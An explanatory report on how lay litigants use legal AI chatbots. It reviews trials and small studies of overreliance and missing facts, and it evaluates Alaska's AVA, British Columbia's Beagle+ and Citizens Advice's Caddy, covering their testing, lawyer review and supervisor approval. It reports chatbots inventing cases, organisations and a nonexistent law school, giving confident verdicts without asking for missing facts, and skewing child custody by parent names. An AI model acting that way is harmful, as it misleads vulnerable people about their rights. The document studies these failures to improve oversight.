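The nearest randomised evidence on lay people comes from two British trials, neither of which concerned courts. The first is reported in *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation. About 5,000 people imagined that their landlord had raised the rent by 35% three months into a one-year tenancy. Using a government web page, they had to work out whether the landlord needed their agreement, when the increase could take effect and what to do next. Some had only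 the page, while others also had one of four chatbot designs. Everyone also did a similar task about health.

People with access to a chatbot gave fewer correct answers across the two tasks than people without one. Those who actually sent it a message did better than those who didn't, but they may already have been more diligent. So the one large trial that included a legal question provides no evidence that offering a chatbot improves decisions. It was harder for the chatbot to help in this trial, though, because everyone already had the right page open. A tenant like Dana would first have to find that page, and BIT expects chatbots to be more useful when people have to search a whole government website.

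In the second trial, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (*Money talks*, 2025) tested savings guidance for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They asked 9,305 adults to choose one of four types of account for an imaginary saver who could put away £200 a month and didn't need the money for a year. With an ordinary page of questions and answers, 49% chose the right account. Adding a chatbot made no difference. With only the chatbot, the share was 12 percentage points lower.

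About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so read no guidance. This can't fully explain the result, because even those who opened it and clicked on at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40% of the time. The chatbot offered three preset follow-up questions. Its answers were written by a language model and reviewed by the researchers in advance, not generated live. The trial therefore shows what can happen when people get reasonable guidance in chatbot form, mostly free of hallucinations.

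The chatbot-only group answered about 83% of questions about the guidance correctly, compared with 85% for the others, but was much worse at applying the guidance to the saver's situation. The same could easily happen in court. Dana might understand from a chatbot that landlords must provide habitable premises without realising that she should mention her broken heater on the answer form. People who had seen the chatbot were also more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, so asking users whether they like a tool is a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

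A much smaller 2024 study by Margaret Hagan, which Sargeant describes in detail, comes closest to directly examining overreliance on legal advice. Fifteen American adults used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to respond to an imaginary eviction notice. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6. Its errors included invented cases and organisations in the wrong jurisdiction, and the participants didn't notice them.

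The participants differed in how they planned to use the AI's output. Two would have used it directly, for example by sending it to the landlord as a statement of their rights. Four picked out particular details, sometimes without checking them. Seven treated it as a starting point and meant to check it elsewhere. These numbers are only suggestive, because the study had 15 participants, no comparison group and an old model. But the participants were relatively well off and confident with technology, so there is no obvious reason to expect litigants in general to do better.

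### What a lay person types

Schneiders and colleagues wrote the questions for their participants, but real litigants write their own, which affects the answers they have to judge. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that the standard tests of legal AI use questions in which a legal expert has already picked out the relevant facts, put them in a sensible order, and made the stage of the case clear. A high score shows what a model can do with good input, which the paper calls the upper bound of its performance. Someone without a lawyer gets something closer to the lower bound, which the usual tests don't measure.

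The same paper reports a small experiment with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exam questions. The researchers added a typing error every two, three or four words, or buried the question among sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. This is weak evidence, because the models are outdated and few people make a mistake in every second word. A stronger model might well handle both the typing errors and the irrelevant sentences.

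Missing facts are a harder problem, because a model can't use facts that the user leaves out. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harašta, 2025) analysed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people submitted to a GPT-4 tool from Frank Bold, a Czech legal group. About 70% of the questions contained no facts about the person's situation. Some were presumably general questions that needed none, but a lawyer would usually want to know more before answering.

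*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined which facts people leave out. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read about a real civil case for two minutes. They then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff, and asked whether their claims would succeed. The law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered important to the dispute, and the other students included 68.1%. The two groups' messages were about the same length, so the other students had mostly written less important details in place of the missing facts.

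Sixteen students is a very small sample, and people know their own lives better than a text they read for two minutes. But both groups worked under the same conditions, and it makes sense that legal training helps people see which facts matter. A litigant without that training may leave out an important fact, and the chatbot may then give an answer that is correct for the question she typed but wrong for her case. She has no reason to doubt the answer, because she doesn't know that anything is missing.

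### An error that one user cannot see

Even a careful user who supplies every fact can't catch some errors. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a realistic Czech divorce case and asked four models how the parents should divide their children's time. In each version, one parent had a serious problem, such as heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The researchers ran every version 20 times, with the parents named either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2.

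Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Adam 27% of the children's time on average when he was violent towards Eve, but gave Eve 68% when she was violent towards him. With the neutral names, the violent parent's share was 29% and 30% in the two cases, so the difference seems to come from the names. Czech law on the care of children after a divorce doesn't distinguish between mothers and fathers.

A father who asked about his own divorce would see only one answer, and it might look sensible. To discover the problem, he would have to enter the case again with the sexes swapped, probably more than once because the answers vary. Nobody in the middle of a divorce is likely to do that, but someone testing the tool before release could do it fairly easily.

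The size of the effect is uncertain. The study reports averages without significance tests, and it used small, cheap versions of most of the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no gap on the same question (23% for Adam and 24% for Eve). The researchers kept only the extracted numbers from most runs, which makes it hard to rule out that the 68% partly reflects confusion about which parent's share the model was reporting.

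### Whether people check

Litigants can fill some gaps in their knowledge by looking things up. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people across the UK (JUSTICE, *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, 2026). Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had used a chatbot for it. Only 6% of these users, or about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone, according to Local Government Lawyer. The average user also consulted other sources, such as search engines, government websites, advice centres or relatives.

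This is encouraging, but people who use another source don't necessarily check the AI's advice against it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 first-hand accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for real legal problems. A minority had checked the advice by asking several AI models or by posting it for other users to criticise. Most accounts mention no checking.

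Owens and colleagues take this to mean that people usually act on the advice because it sounds like a lawyer's and reassures them. They may be right, but someone telling a story on Reddit could easily leave out a dull detail such as looking up the statute. Some of the checking people did is also weaker than it looks, because two chatbots trained on much the same text may give the same outdated deadline, and their agreement would make the user more confident in it.

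In an experiment on ordinary information questions, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants a chatbot and ways to check its answers. Some checked every time, and others never felt the need to. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more if its tone was warm rather than neutral. Knowing more about how chatbots work made them more accurate in those cases. The questions weren't legal, but the effect of warmth is worrying for litigants, who are often frightened and may welcome a kind reply.

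### Warnings

Telling users that the AI can be wrong is the easiest way to try to make them more careful, but it did not reduce their trust in AI in BIT's trial. The trial included two chatbot designs that filled the whole page, only one of which flagged the risks of AI. Seeing either design made people trust AI more, with 59% of each group saying that AI was trustworthy, compared with 46% of those who saw no chatbot. Hagan's participants also largely ignored warnings about using Bard for legal advice, and some resisted them.

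But trusting AI in general is different from accepting a particular wrong answer. BIT didn't compare how people responded to right and wrong answers, so the trial can't show whether a warning helps people catch more of the wrong ones. The usual warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", probably helps little because it appears under correct and incorrect answers alike, so Dana can't use it to decide which sentence to doubt.

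A more specific warning might work better. Sargeant summarises a test of early chatbots on questions about English law, in which 21% of the first answers were about the wrong jurisdiction, mostly the United States. Most people could spot this mistake if they saw an on-screen warning to check which country or county the answer was about, because they wouldn't need to know any law. This is a guess, since none of these trials tested such a warning.

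### Changing how the chatbot answers

A chatbot could also say how sure it is of each claim. Unlike a general warning, this would direct the user's attention to the weak parts of an answer. There doesn't seem to be an experiment on whether this helps lay people with legal questions. It can only work if the chatbot expresses doubt about the claims that are likely to be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave three advanced models requests with crucial facts missing, the models pointed this out only 4% to 7% of the time. In 34% to 41% of cases they simply predicted the verdict.

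Schneiders and colleagues note that lawyers tend to hedge while language models often sound overconfident, which might be one reason their participants preferred the model. If the lawyers' advice was correct, their hedging may have put people off following it. A chatbot that hedged everything would have the same problem.

Links to sources only help users who follow them, and the people in *The Decision to Verify* who never check would presumably not click on them. Users who do click need some legal skill to notice that a statute doesn't say what the chatbot claims, so links help most when the answer is a plain fact, such as a court's address or a fee.

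It may be better to have the chatbot ask questions before it answers. Zhang and colleagues built a test from 432 Chinese civil judgments, each rewritten as two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one with important facts missing. Models could ask for more information before predicting how the court had ruled on each claim. Asking generally improved their predictions for the incomplete conversations, but those predictions still scored about 24% lower on average than predictions from the complete ones.

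The models weren't especially good at asking for missing facts. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 0.72 out of 1 at judging whether it had enough facts. When the instructions forced it to ask, it asked a useful question in 74% of the incomplete cases. The prompt also made models tend to ask too much, which the researchers consider a smaller risk than asking too little.

In this test, a second AI model played the client. It was given the key facts and told to answer with the relevant ones. A real tenant might misunderstand a question, give up after the third question or be embarrassed by the truth. The score also measures the model's prediction, not whether a person would make a better decision. Even so, this looks like the most promising of these measures, because it asks litigants for something they know. Dana can easily answer "Has anything in the apartment stopped working?" even though she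 can't tell whether a draft has left out a defence.

The last option is forced confirmation, where the tool does not produce a document until the user has confirmed certain points. This would reach people who never check unprompted. Again, there seems to be no experiment with lay people and legal documents, and the details would probably matter a great deal. In the savings trial by Ahmed and colleagues, a quarter of the chatbot-only group skipped the only guidance on offer, so many users would presumably tick a box without reading the text beside it. Dana would find it harder to respond without thinking if she had to type in the date she received the summons and choose who handed it to her. This would catch a wrong date or the wrong method of delivery, but not a tool that was still using the old five-day rule.

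## Two legal information chatbots, tested before release in Alaska and reviewed afterwards in British Columbia

Litigants without a lawyer have difficulty checking the law themselves, so an organisation that offers them a chatbot can have lawyers check its answers. The lawyers can test the chatbot before its release, or read past conversations and fix whatever went wrong. Neither check delays the user, whereas having someone approve each answer before sending it would.

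Alaska's court system spent more than a year developing and testing a chatbot called AVA before releasing it in January 2026. People's Law School, a non-profit in British Columbia, also tested its chatbot, Beagle+, before release. For at least the first year and a half after release, the non-profit's lawyers read every conversation the public had with it. Both chatbots explain the law but do not write court papers.

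### AVA's sources and limits

The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Someone whose parent has died might ask whether they need a probate case, which form to use, or what the personal representative (the person the court authorises to settle the estate) has to do.

According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, everything AVA provides comes from the court's own web pages. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes how staff turned common questions from the court's material into question-and-answer pairs during development. AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer from this collection.

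The restriction makes AVA easier to check because staff have to keep only one collection correct, and that collection contains no Tennessee rules. But AVA can still give a wrong answer from a correct page, and an outdated page could mislead a user as the old five-day packet could mislead Dana.

Each answer comes with links to the pages it is based on, and the FAQ urges users to double-check. A user who follows the links may notice that an answer misstates a page, but not that the page is outdated, because the answer would match it.

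According to the FAQ, AVA won't give legal advice, tell users what to do in their cases, predict what will happen or represent anyone. It also doesn't file documents or cover other types of case or other states' laws. It can't review a will or a completed form, so it could send someone to the right form but couldn't detect that she had filled it in wrongly.

AVA can ask follow-up questions, which is promising because litigants often leave out facts that matter. In Cyberjustice Laboratory's example, when someone asks "Do I need to go to court?", AVA asks about the type of probate and the value of the estate. But the FAQ tells users not to enter any personal, private or financial information. Its examples are names, addresses, banking details and social security numbers, so a rough value for the estate is probably fine. A cautious user might still withhold it and get a vaguer answer.

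### How three months became more than a year

Stacey Marz, the Alaska court system's administrative director, wanted a cheap version of the state's family law helpline, on which court employees give free guidance. The National Center for State Courts paid for the start of the work, and Tom Martin, a lawyer who founded the legal AI company LawDroid, built the chatbot, AVA. The team expected the work to take three months, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). AVA was in final testing by February 2025, according to Runyon's *Chatbots for justice* (2025), but it was not released to the public for another eleven months.

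One reason was that AVA kept going beyond its sources, whichever model the team used. When a tester asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Alaskans might notice that mistake, but an invented exception to a filing rule would be much harder to spot and far more dangerous to someone settling an estate.

Early versions also offered condolences, but the people who tried them were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the team removed most of them. User testing revealed this problem, which a lawyer checking only for legal errors would probably have missed. The change may also have made users less likely to accept wrong answers, since people in one experiment agreed with wrong answers more when the chatbot's tone was warm.

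Marz told NBC News that with other technology she is happy to release a basic version and improve it later. She thought the AVA chatbot had to be 100% accurate, because people would act on its answers and could harm themselves or the estate if something was wrong or missing. The court kept its cautionary wording even after the testing, according to Thomson Reuters Institute.

The court lowered its goal during the project. Marz had hoped the chatbot could do what a human facilitator at the self-help centre does, which is listen to a person's situation and give guidance that fits it. By January 2026 she was no longer confident that a chatbot could do this, because some answers were still inaccurate or incomplete, though she thought better models might change that.

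Most of the cost was probably staff time. Under one set-up, answering 20 questions cost about 11 cents, or $5.50 per thousand. The team consisted of the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys. Runyon reports that an initial project commonly takes about 30% of each member's time. Five people working at that rate for 15 months would put in nearly two years of one person's work, though this is a rough guess because the workload presumably rose and fell.

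### The test questions

The team tested AVA with 91 questions that court users might ask. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, team members put each question to AVA, recorded the answer, and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then adjusted the chatbot, and the team tested it again.

The long list, Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), has 89 entries, including two questions that appear twice. Many are general questions about probate, such as how long a case takes. Others are specific to Alaska, such as who inherits stock in an Alaska Native corporation or whether an estate can lease out a fishing permit.

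Some entries check what AVA does when a conversation goes beyond probate. In one, the user asks AVA to act as their lawyer, and another is just "My husband hits me." If a chatbot replied only that it covers probate, it would be accurate, but someone in danger could be left with no phone number to call.

The list also includes near-duplicates, such as "How do I sell my mom's house?" and "How do I sell my dead mom's house?" Including such pairs is a sensible way to test whether the answer depends on wording. Here it possibly should, because the mother in the first question may be alive.

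The full list took too long to run and mark, since a person had to read every answer. The team therefore shortened it to 16 questions, according to Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services. Some were questions that AVA had previously got wrong, some were complicated, and some were basic ones that she expected people to ask often. (The podcast's page gives the number as 15, but the short list from Court Leader has 16.)

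The short list leaves out the violent husband, the request for a lawyer and the fishing permits. It includes a few new questions, such as how to close a case, but uses two of its 16 places for the similar questions of which bills and which creditors to pay first. The list looks like a reasonable way to check quickly that old mistakes haven't come back, though it is much less likely to find new ones. Quick checks matter because AI companies keep replacing their models, and Martin expects the team to need regular checks when they do.

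### How much a perfect score would prove

The court doesn't appear to have published AVA's final score. Even if AVA answered every test question correctly, it could still be wrong about untested ones, though the number of questions in the test would limit how often.

Let p be the share of users' questions that AVA would get wrong. If testers draw n of those questions at random, the chance that AVA gets them all right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

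(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 91 questions, p is 3.2%. A chatbot that got 3.2% of questions wrong would have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score, and a worse chatbot would have a smaller chance. The right-hand column below shows the chance that a test of each size would reveal at least one error if the chatbot got 5% of questions wrong.

| Questions drawn at random | Upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score | Chance of finding an error if 5% of answers are wrong |
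|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 56% |
| 42 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 91 | 3.2% | 99% |
| 299 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |

No finite test can demonstrate the 100% accuracy that Marz wanted. A chatbot that answered 91 random questions correctly could still get about 32 in every thousand wrong. Cutting the list to 16 saves a lot of reading, but a chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty would answer all 16 correctly almost half the time.

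These percentages don't apply to AVA's real test, because the formula works only if testers draw questions at random from those people will ask. Alaska's team chose its questions by hand, which can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with 1% of answers wrong, and half are hard, with 9% wrong. The true error rate is 5%. The chatbot would get a perfect score on 91 easy questions about 40% of the time, but on 91 random questions less than 1% of the time. A list of only hard questions would exaggerate the error rate.

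A bigger problem is that LawDroid used the test results to improve AVA, and the team then tested it on the same questions. This is a good way to fix those answers, but for a fair estimate of AVA's performance, the team would have needed separate questions that played no part in the improvements. Repeated and near-identical questions also add less information than the formula assumes.

Hand-picked questions are still useful. A random sample of 91 might include nobody who mentions violence, and the questions where a bad answer does the most harm can be rare. It would be best to use random questions to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong and hand-picked ones to look for dangerous failures. But before release, a court has no conversations with its new chatbot to sample from. It could use questions people have asked its staff, but people may write differently to a chatbot.

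### AVA since its release

AVA was still available in May 2026 on the Alaska Court System's web page *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. The court system doesn't seem to have published figures on how many people use it or how often its answers are wrong.

The court will be able to find out, because it keeps a transcript of the questions and answers. According to the FAQ, an outside organisation might audit them and publish a report. The court could also look for an effect on cases, for example by comparing how many probate forms its staff had to send back before and after January 2026. A fall wouldn't prove that AVA was responsible, but it would be more informative than a count of visitors.

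### Beagle+ and its 42 questions

People's Law School had real questions to test with because it had run an older chatbot, Beagle, since 2020. Beagle+ replaced it in February 2024. It covers everyday legal problems in British Columbia, so only some of its users are in a court case. Like AVA, it retrieves passages from its owner's material, in this case two websites that volunteer lawyers review. A program refreshes the collection every night, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory, so both corrections and new errors on the websites soon reach the chatbot.

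The school's test consisted of 42 questions from real people, which it deliberately made challenging. People’s Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) divides them into five groups:

- Eight were high-risk questions that the websites answer very well.
- Eight were questions that the websites don't answer at all.
- Nine had no answer on the websites, although the websites cover the general topic.
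- Five required up-to-date knowledge of the law.
- Twelve came from recent conversations with the old chatbot, to bring in common problems and a wider range of topics.

At least 17 of the 42 questions therefore had no answer in the material. They test whether the chatbot responds that it has no answer or gives a made-up one. The nine on familiar topics may be the hardest, because the search will find pages that look relevant and the model may give an answer that those pages don't support.

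For each question, the school wrote an ideal response and a list of key points. Three lawyers then assessed each of the chatbot's answers for safety and value. An answer counted as safe if it was legally accurate on points that affect someone's rights or the steps they might take, so a slightly wrong agency name didn't count against it. They judged value by tone, helpfulness, and whether the wording would help the person take a next step.

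The school published results for seven versions from autumn 2023, five of which are shown below. The "instructions" are the standing directions that the model receives with every question.

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first instructions | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, first instructions | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
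| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

The school concludes that the answers became steadily safer and more valuable, and it is clearly right about their value. The number of very valuable answers rose from one to ten when the third set of instructions told the model to include links and write at about the level of a 13-year-old, and then to 25 with a newer model. The safety results are less clear. They improved early on and then stayed at about 40 out of 42, and a difference of one or two answers could easily be chance.

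GPT-4 Turbo, the last version in the table, still gave one very unsafe answer, so the 6.9% bound for a perfect score doesn't apply. A similar calculation for one error in 42 gives an upper bound of about 11%, again assuming random questions. The school picked difficult ones, so the error rate on ordinary users' questions may well have been lower. But it also used the test to choose and improve its versions, which could have made the measured error rate too low.

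People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) puts the chatbot's accuracy at 70% in April 2023, 80% in October, 90% in December and 99% at the launch in February 2024. Holding the chatbot back when it was 90% accurate took some discipline. However, the 99% figure can't come from a single run of the 42-question test, because one error would lower the score to 97.6%.

The school has published the questions and ideal responses, which helps other organisations but may make the test less reliable. If an AI company trains a new model on text that includes them, the model could score well partly because it has memorised the answers. Speakers on a panel in January 2026 recommended keeping the main test set private where possible, according to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026). That article is an AI-written summary of the event,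 so its details may not be fully accurate.

### Lawyers who read every conversation

Reviewers who read real conversations don't have to guess what people will ask. The school's lawyers read every conversation from the day of the launch, and after a year they had judged 99% to be legally accurate. They had reviewed more than 5,300 interactions by February 2025, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory, so the remaining 1% would be roughly 50.

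The school says it dealt with all of them. In about half the cases, its own web content was at fault, so the team changed or added to the text and asked the chatbot the same questions again, with excellent results. For the rest, it changed the chatbot's standing instructions. For example, Beagle+ now asks which level of court is involved if the conversation doesn't make that clear.

That fix shows that reviewing real conversations can reveal problems a test misses. Someone who writes a test question usually knows which court she has in mind and may mention it without thinking. Real users leave the court out, and a lawyer who reads enough of their conversations will notice.

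But 99% is the share of conversations the lawyers approved, and the share of errors they catch is unknown. For example, if they flag 50 of 5,000 conversations but notice only half of all errors, 100 conversations contained an error and the true accuracy is 98%. If they notice only one error in five, it is 95%. The school could measure how many errors the lawyers catch by mixing in answers known to be wrong, or by having another lawyer reread a sample without seeing the first verdict. It doesn't appear to have published such a check.

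The reviewers are the lawyers who develop the school's content. They know the material well, so they should quickly spot a misreading, but they may also believe any mistake the material contains. They see only what the user typed, so they too can miss a fact the user left out.

An outside audit can help with the problem of people evaluating their own work. In *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues (2026) examined a chatbot for people with family law or probate cases in Nevada's courts. They rated its answers in 1,462 sessions on a five-point scale (Duke Law, *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful*, 2026). About 46% were "helpful and actionable", meaning they were correct and included a next step the user could take. About 1%, or roughly 15 sessions, were "harmful", meaning the answer was wrong or misleading and following it might hurt the user.

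The harmful share matches the 1% that the lawyers flagged for Beagle+, but the chatbots and the grading scales differ. Only 46% of the answers received the top grade, although very few were dangerous. A chatbot could therefore be legally accurate 99% of the time and still often leave people unsure what to do next. The auditors also recommended that the Nevada chatbot get better at recognising high-risk situations and suggesting a call to 911 or child protective services. Alaska's long list tested for such situations, but its short list doesn't.

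### Reading only what the AI flags

Reviewing every conversation takes more work as a chatbot becomes popular. In August 2025 the school's lawyers were still doing so, but in *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025) People's Law School announced a trial of automated scoring to reduce the manual work over time. By January 2026, according to Citizen Portal, a language model scored the conversations against set criteria and flagged some for human review. The reviewers could then confirm or overrule its assessment. Their work took about 0.4 of a full-time post.

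That is about 15 hours a week. Beagle+ had handled more than 15,000 conversations in its first two years, or about 150 a week. Reviewers reading them all in 15 hours would have six minutes for each, which is enough to read a short exchange but often not enough to look up the law behind it. If the AI flagged one in ten for review, they would have an hour for each. Either way, the review costs much more than the chatbot itself, since Runyon reports that the OpenAI model behind Beagle+ cost no more than $75 a month.

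If the scoring model doesn't flag an error, no human sees it. This is most likely when the scoring model makes the same mistake as the chatbot. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations contain an error, and the model flags 100 conversations, including seven of the ten. The reviewers read those 100 and notice six of the errors, so the whole system catches 60%. A colleague could find the seventh error by rereading the flagged conversations, but the reviewers have no way to know about the three that weren't flagged.

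They could find out by also reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. In this example, reading 100 of the 900 would give them about a 30% chance of finding at least one of the three errors. Doing the same for ten batches of this size would raise the chance to about 97%. The panel recommended human audits based on sampling or severity, but it isn't clear how many unflagged conversations the school's reviewers read.

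A random sample of past conversations also meets the condition that Alaska's test questions could not meet. If reviewers read 299 of them and find every answer correct, the upper bound of 1% on the error rate holds for the period sampled, as long as the reviewers would have recognised an error. The school needs a new sample whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

### Why user ratings don't reveal wrong answers

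Users can also rate Beagle+ with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In 2024, 79% of those who gave a rating found it helpful. By January 2026 the overall figure was 82%, and it was about 90% in a group of roughly 1,000 interactions after the school switched to GPT-4.1, according to Citizen Portal.

These ratings don't measure accuracy. An early version of Beagle+ reinforced the common but false belief that private car sales in British Columbia are always final. An invented user, Leo, buys a used car from a neighbour and finds a serious fault the next day. He asks whether he can get his money back, and the chatbot tells him he can't because the sale was private, as he had feared. He gives the answer a thumbs up because it was quick and clear, and he drops a claim he might have won.

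If Leo had known enough to mark the answer as wrong, he probably wouldn't have needed to ask. He also rates the answer before acting on it. When a friend later tells him that the rule is more complicated, he is unlikely to go back and change his rating.

A thumbs down isn't much help in finding errors either. About 21% of ratings in 2024 were negative, but the lawyers found legal problems in only 1% of conversations. If the lawyers were roughly right, and people who left ratings were fairly typical, at least 20 of every 21 negative ratings were about something else. Some users may have disliked a correct answer because it was bad news. Others may have been annoyed to be told that Beagle+ had nothing on their question, although the school wants it to respond that way.

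The rise to 90% is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so the users and their questions may have changed along with the model. The number of users who left a rating isn't public. A newer model may also get better ratings partly because it writes more pleasantly. According to People's Law School's *Beagle+*, the chatbot now runs on ChatGPT-5.4, so even the 90% describes an earlier version.

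The school compares its 79% with a Canadian survey in which 77% of people found legal professionals helpful. The comparison isn't fair, because someone who rates a chatbot may have asked one question a minute earlier, while someone who hired a lawyer may have been through a long dispute and lost it. Ratings are still worth collecting, because they can reveal confusing or useless answers that a lawyer would approve as accurate.

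### Helping the next user but not the last

A lawyer who read Leo's conversation would spot the error at once. She could correct the web page or the instructions so that the next person to ask about a private car sale would get a better answer. But she couldn't tell Leo about the error, because Beagle+ is anonymous (People's Law School, *People's Law wins innovation award*, 2026). The school also can't find out what he did with the answer or how his dispute ended. There don't appear to be any figures on whether Beagle+ improves the results of people's cases.

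The benefit of review depends on whether the error would recur. If 200 people a year ask about private car sales and a lawyer corrects the mistake after the third, she protects the other 197. If the error arose from unusual facts, correcting it may help nobody. Faster review means fewer people get the same bad answer, but even a lawyer who reads every conversation the next morning is too late to help someone who acted the night before.

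AVA has the same limitation. The court keeps transcripts but tells users not to give their names or addresses, so if an auditor later found a wrong answer, the court would generally have no way to warn the person who received it.

The organisations could ask for an email address, but users would then have to identify themselves, and some would stop asking questions. People tell legal chatbots about violence at home, debts and family disputes, and Keith Porcaro, the Duke law professor who led the Nevada audit, warns that such tools need to protect this information, including from government subpoenas. The organisations could instead give each conversation a random code, which the user could enter later to see whether a lawyer had corrected the answer. This would preserve anonymity, but it would help only people who remembered to check back before acting.

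## Supervisor approval of every answer at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, has an AI tool called Caddy that drafts answers for its advisers. A supervisor has to approve each draft before the adviser sees it, and the client never deals with the AI.

The Citizens Advice network has 270 local organisations and advised 2.8 million people in 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. People often ask it about benefits, debt or energy bills, and only some of them are in a court case. The evidence on Caddy therefore covers advice in general, and nobody appears to have studied its effect on litigants in person.

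### Two people between the AI and the client

The Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, built a prototype of Caddy in about four weeks. A sturdier version took about a year, with help from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services. In March 2025 Caddy ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to *Building Caddy*, a Q&A from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO).

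Before Caddy, a trainee adviser with a hard question messaged a supervisor, who worked out the legal issue and suggested what to do. As demand grew, supervisors couldn't keep up and clients waited longer. With Caddy, the supervisor starts from a draft answer.

Suppose that Carol, an invented client, has received court papers about an old credit card debt:

1. Carol explains her problem to an adviser.
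2. The adviser types a question to Caddy in the office's usual chat software.
3. Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links.
4. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.
5. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer and the supervisor's additions. After a thumbs down, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*, the software's documentation.
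6. The adviser explains the answer to Carol in a way that fits her situation.

The supervisor knows the law but hasn't spoken to Carol, and the adviser who has may be a trainee who doesn't know which facts matter. If the adviser forgets to mention when the papers arrived, the supervisor may approve a correct account of the time limit that still leaves Carol with the wrong last day. But the supervisor can reject the draft and write "When did she get them?", and the adviser can ask Carol while she is still on the phone, which isn't possible for reviewers who read transcripts later.

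Approval has a regulatory purpose too. Some offices give immigration advice, which requires accreditation. Stuart Pearson, who leads the work on Caddy, told the SCVO audience that Caddy complies because it doesn't give advice directly and a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates every response.

### The trial

i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports the first results, from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used the tool. About 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice. They were also one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

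There doesn't seem to be a full report on Caddy. *Insights*, i.AI's list of its publications up to June 2026, includes evaluations of several other tools but only a blog post about Caddy. The published summaries omit whether i.AI randomised offices, advisers or calls, and how many calls the control group handled.

This matters because the pilot ran for four to six weeks in just six offices, according to Stanford Law School. If i.AI assigned whole offices to use Caddy or not, one excellent supervisor could account for much of the difference. If it assigned individual advisers, those without Caddy could have asked a colleague who had it. According to *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), people in the control groups of i.AI's trials have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool being tested. That would make the tool's measured benefit too small.

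The time saving is fairly believable. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from 10 minutes to four (a 60% drop, though it says 50%). The four minutes include the supervisor's check, according to *Caddy*, a government summary of the project.

The confidence result is harder to interpret. "Twice as likely" could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. Advisers would also feel surer of an answer that a supervisor had approved, whether or not it was correct.

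The same government summary states that advisers were more likely to resolve a problem, but the finding is based on advisers' reports that they could resolve it. Nobody appears to have asked the clients in the trial whether their problems were resolved. The Greater Manchester group does survey its clients, and 73% said their problem was at least partly resolved, according to Citizens Advice SORT Group's *Report and financial statements for year ending 31 March 2025* (2025). But the accounts don't separate clients whose advisers used Caddy from the rest.

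### What an 80% approval rate can hide

Stanford Law School takes the 80% to mean that Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times". That would follow only if supervisors stopped every wrong draft and never revised a correct one. They probably did revise some correct drafts, since a draft can be accurate but incomplete, and Caddy's two sources didn't always cover specialised benefit or debt questions. Vague questions from advisers also led to weaker drafts.

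Each row below is an invented set of 100 drafts with an approval rate of 80%.

| Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts stopped | Correct drafts revised | Approved unchanged | Wrong drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 13 | 80 | 3 |
| 30 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 15 |

The published figures are consistent with both the first row, where no client gets a wrong answer, and the last row, where 15 do. A larger trial wouldn't help tell them apart, because the sampling error on 80% of 1,000 calls is already only about 2.5 percentage points.

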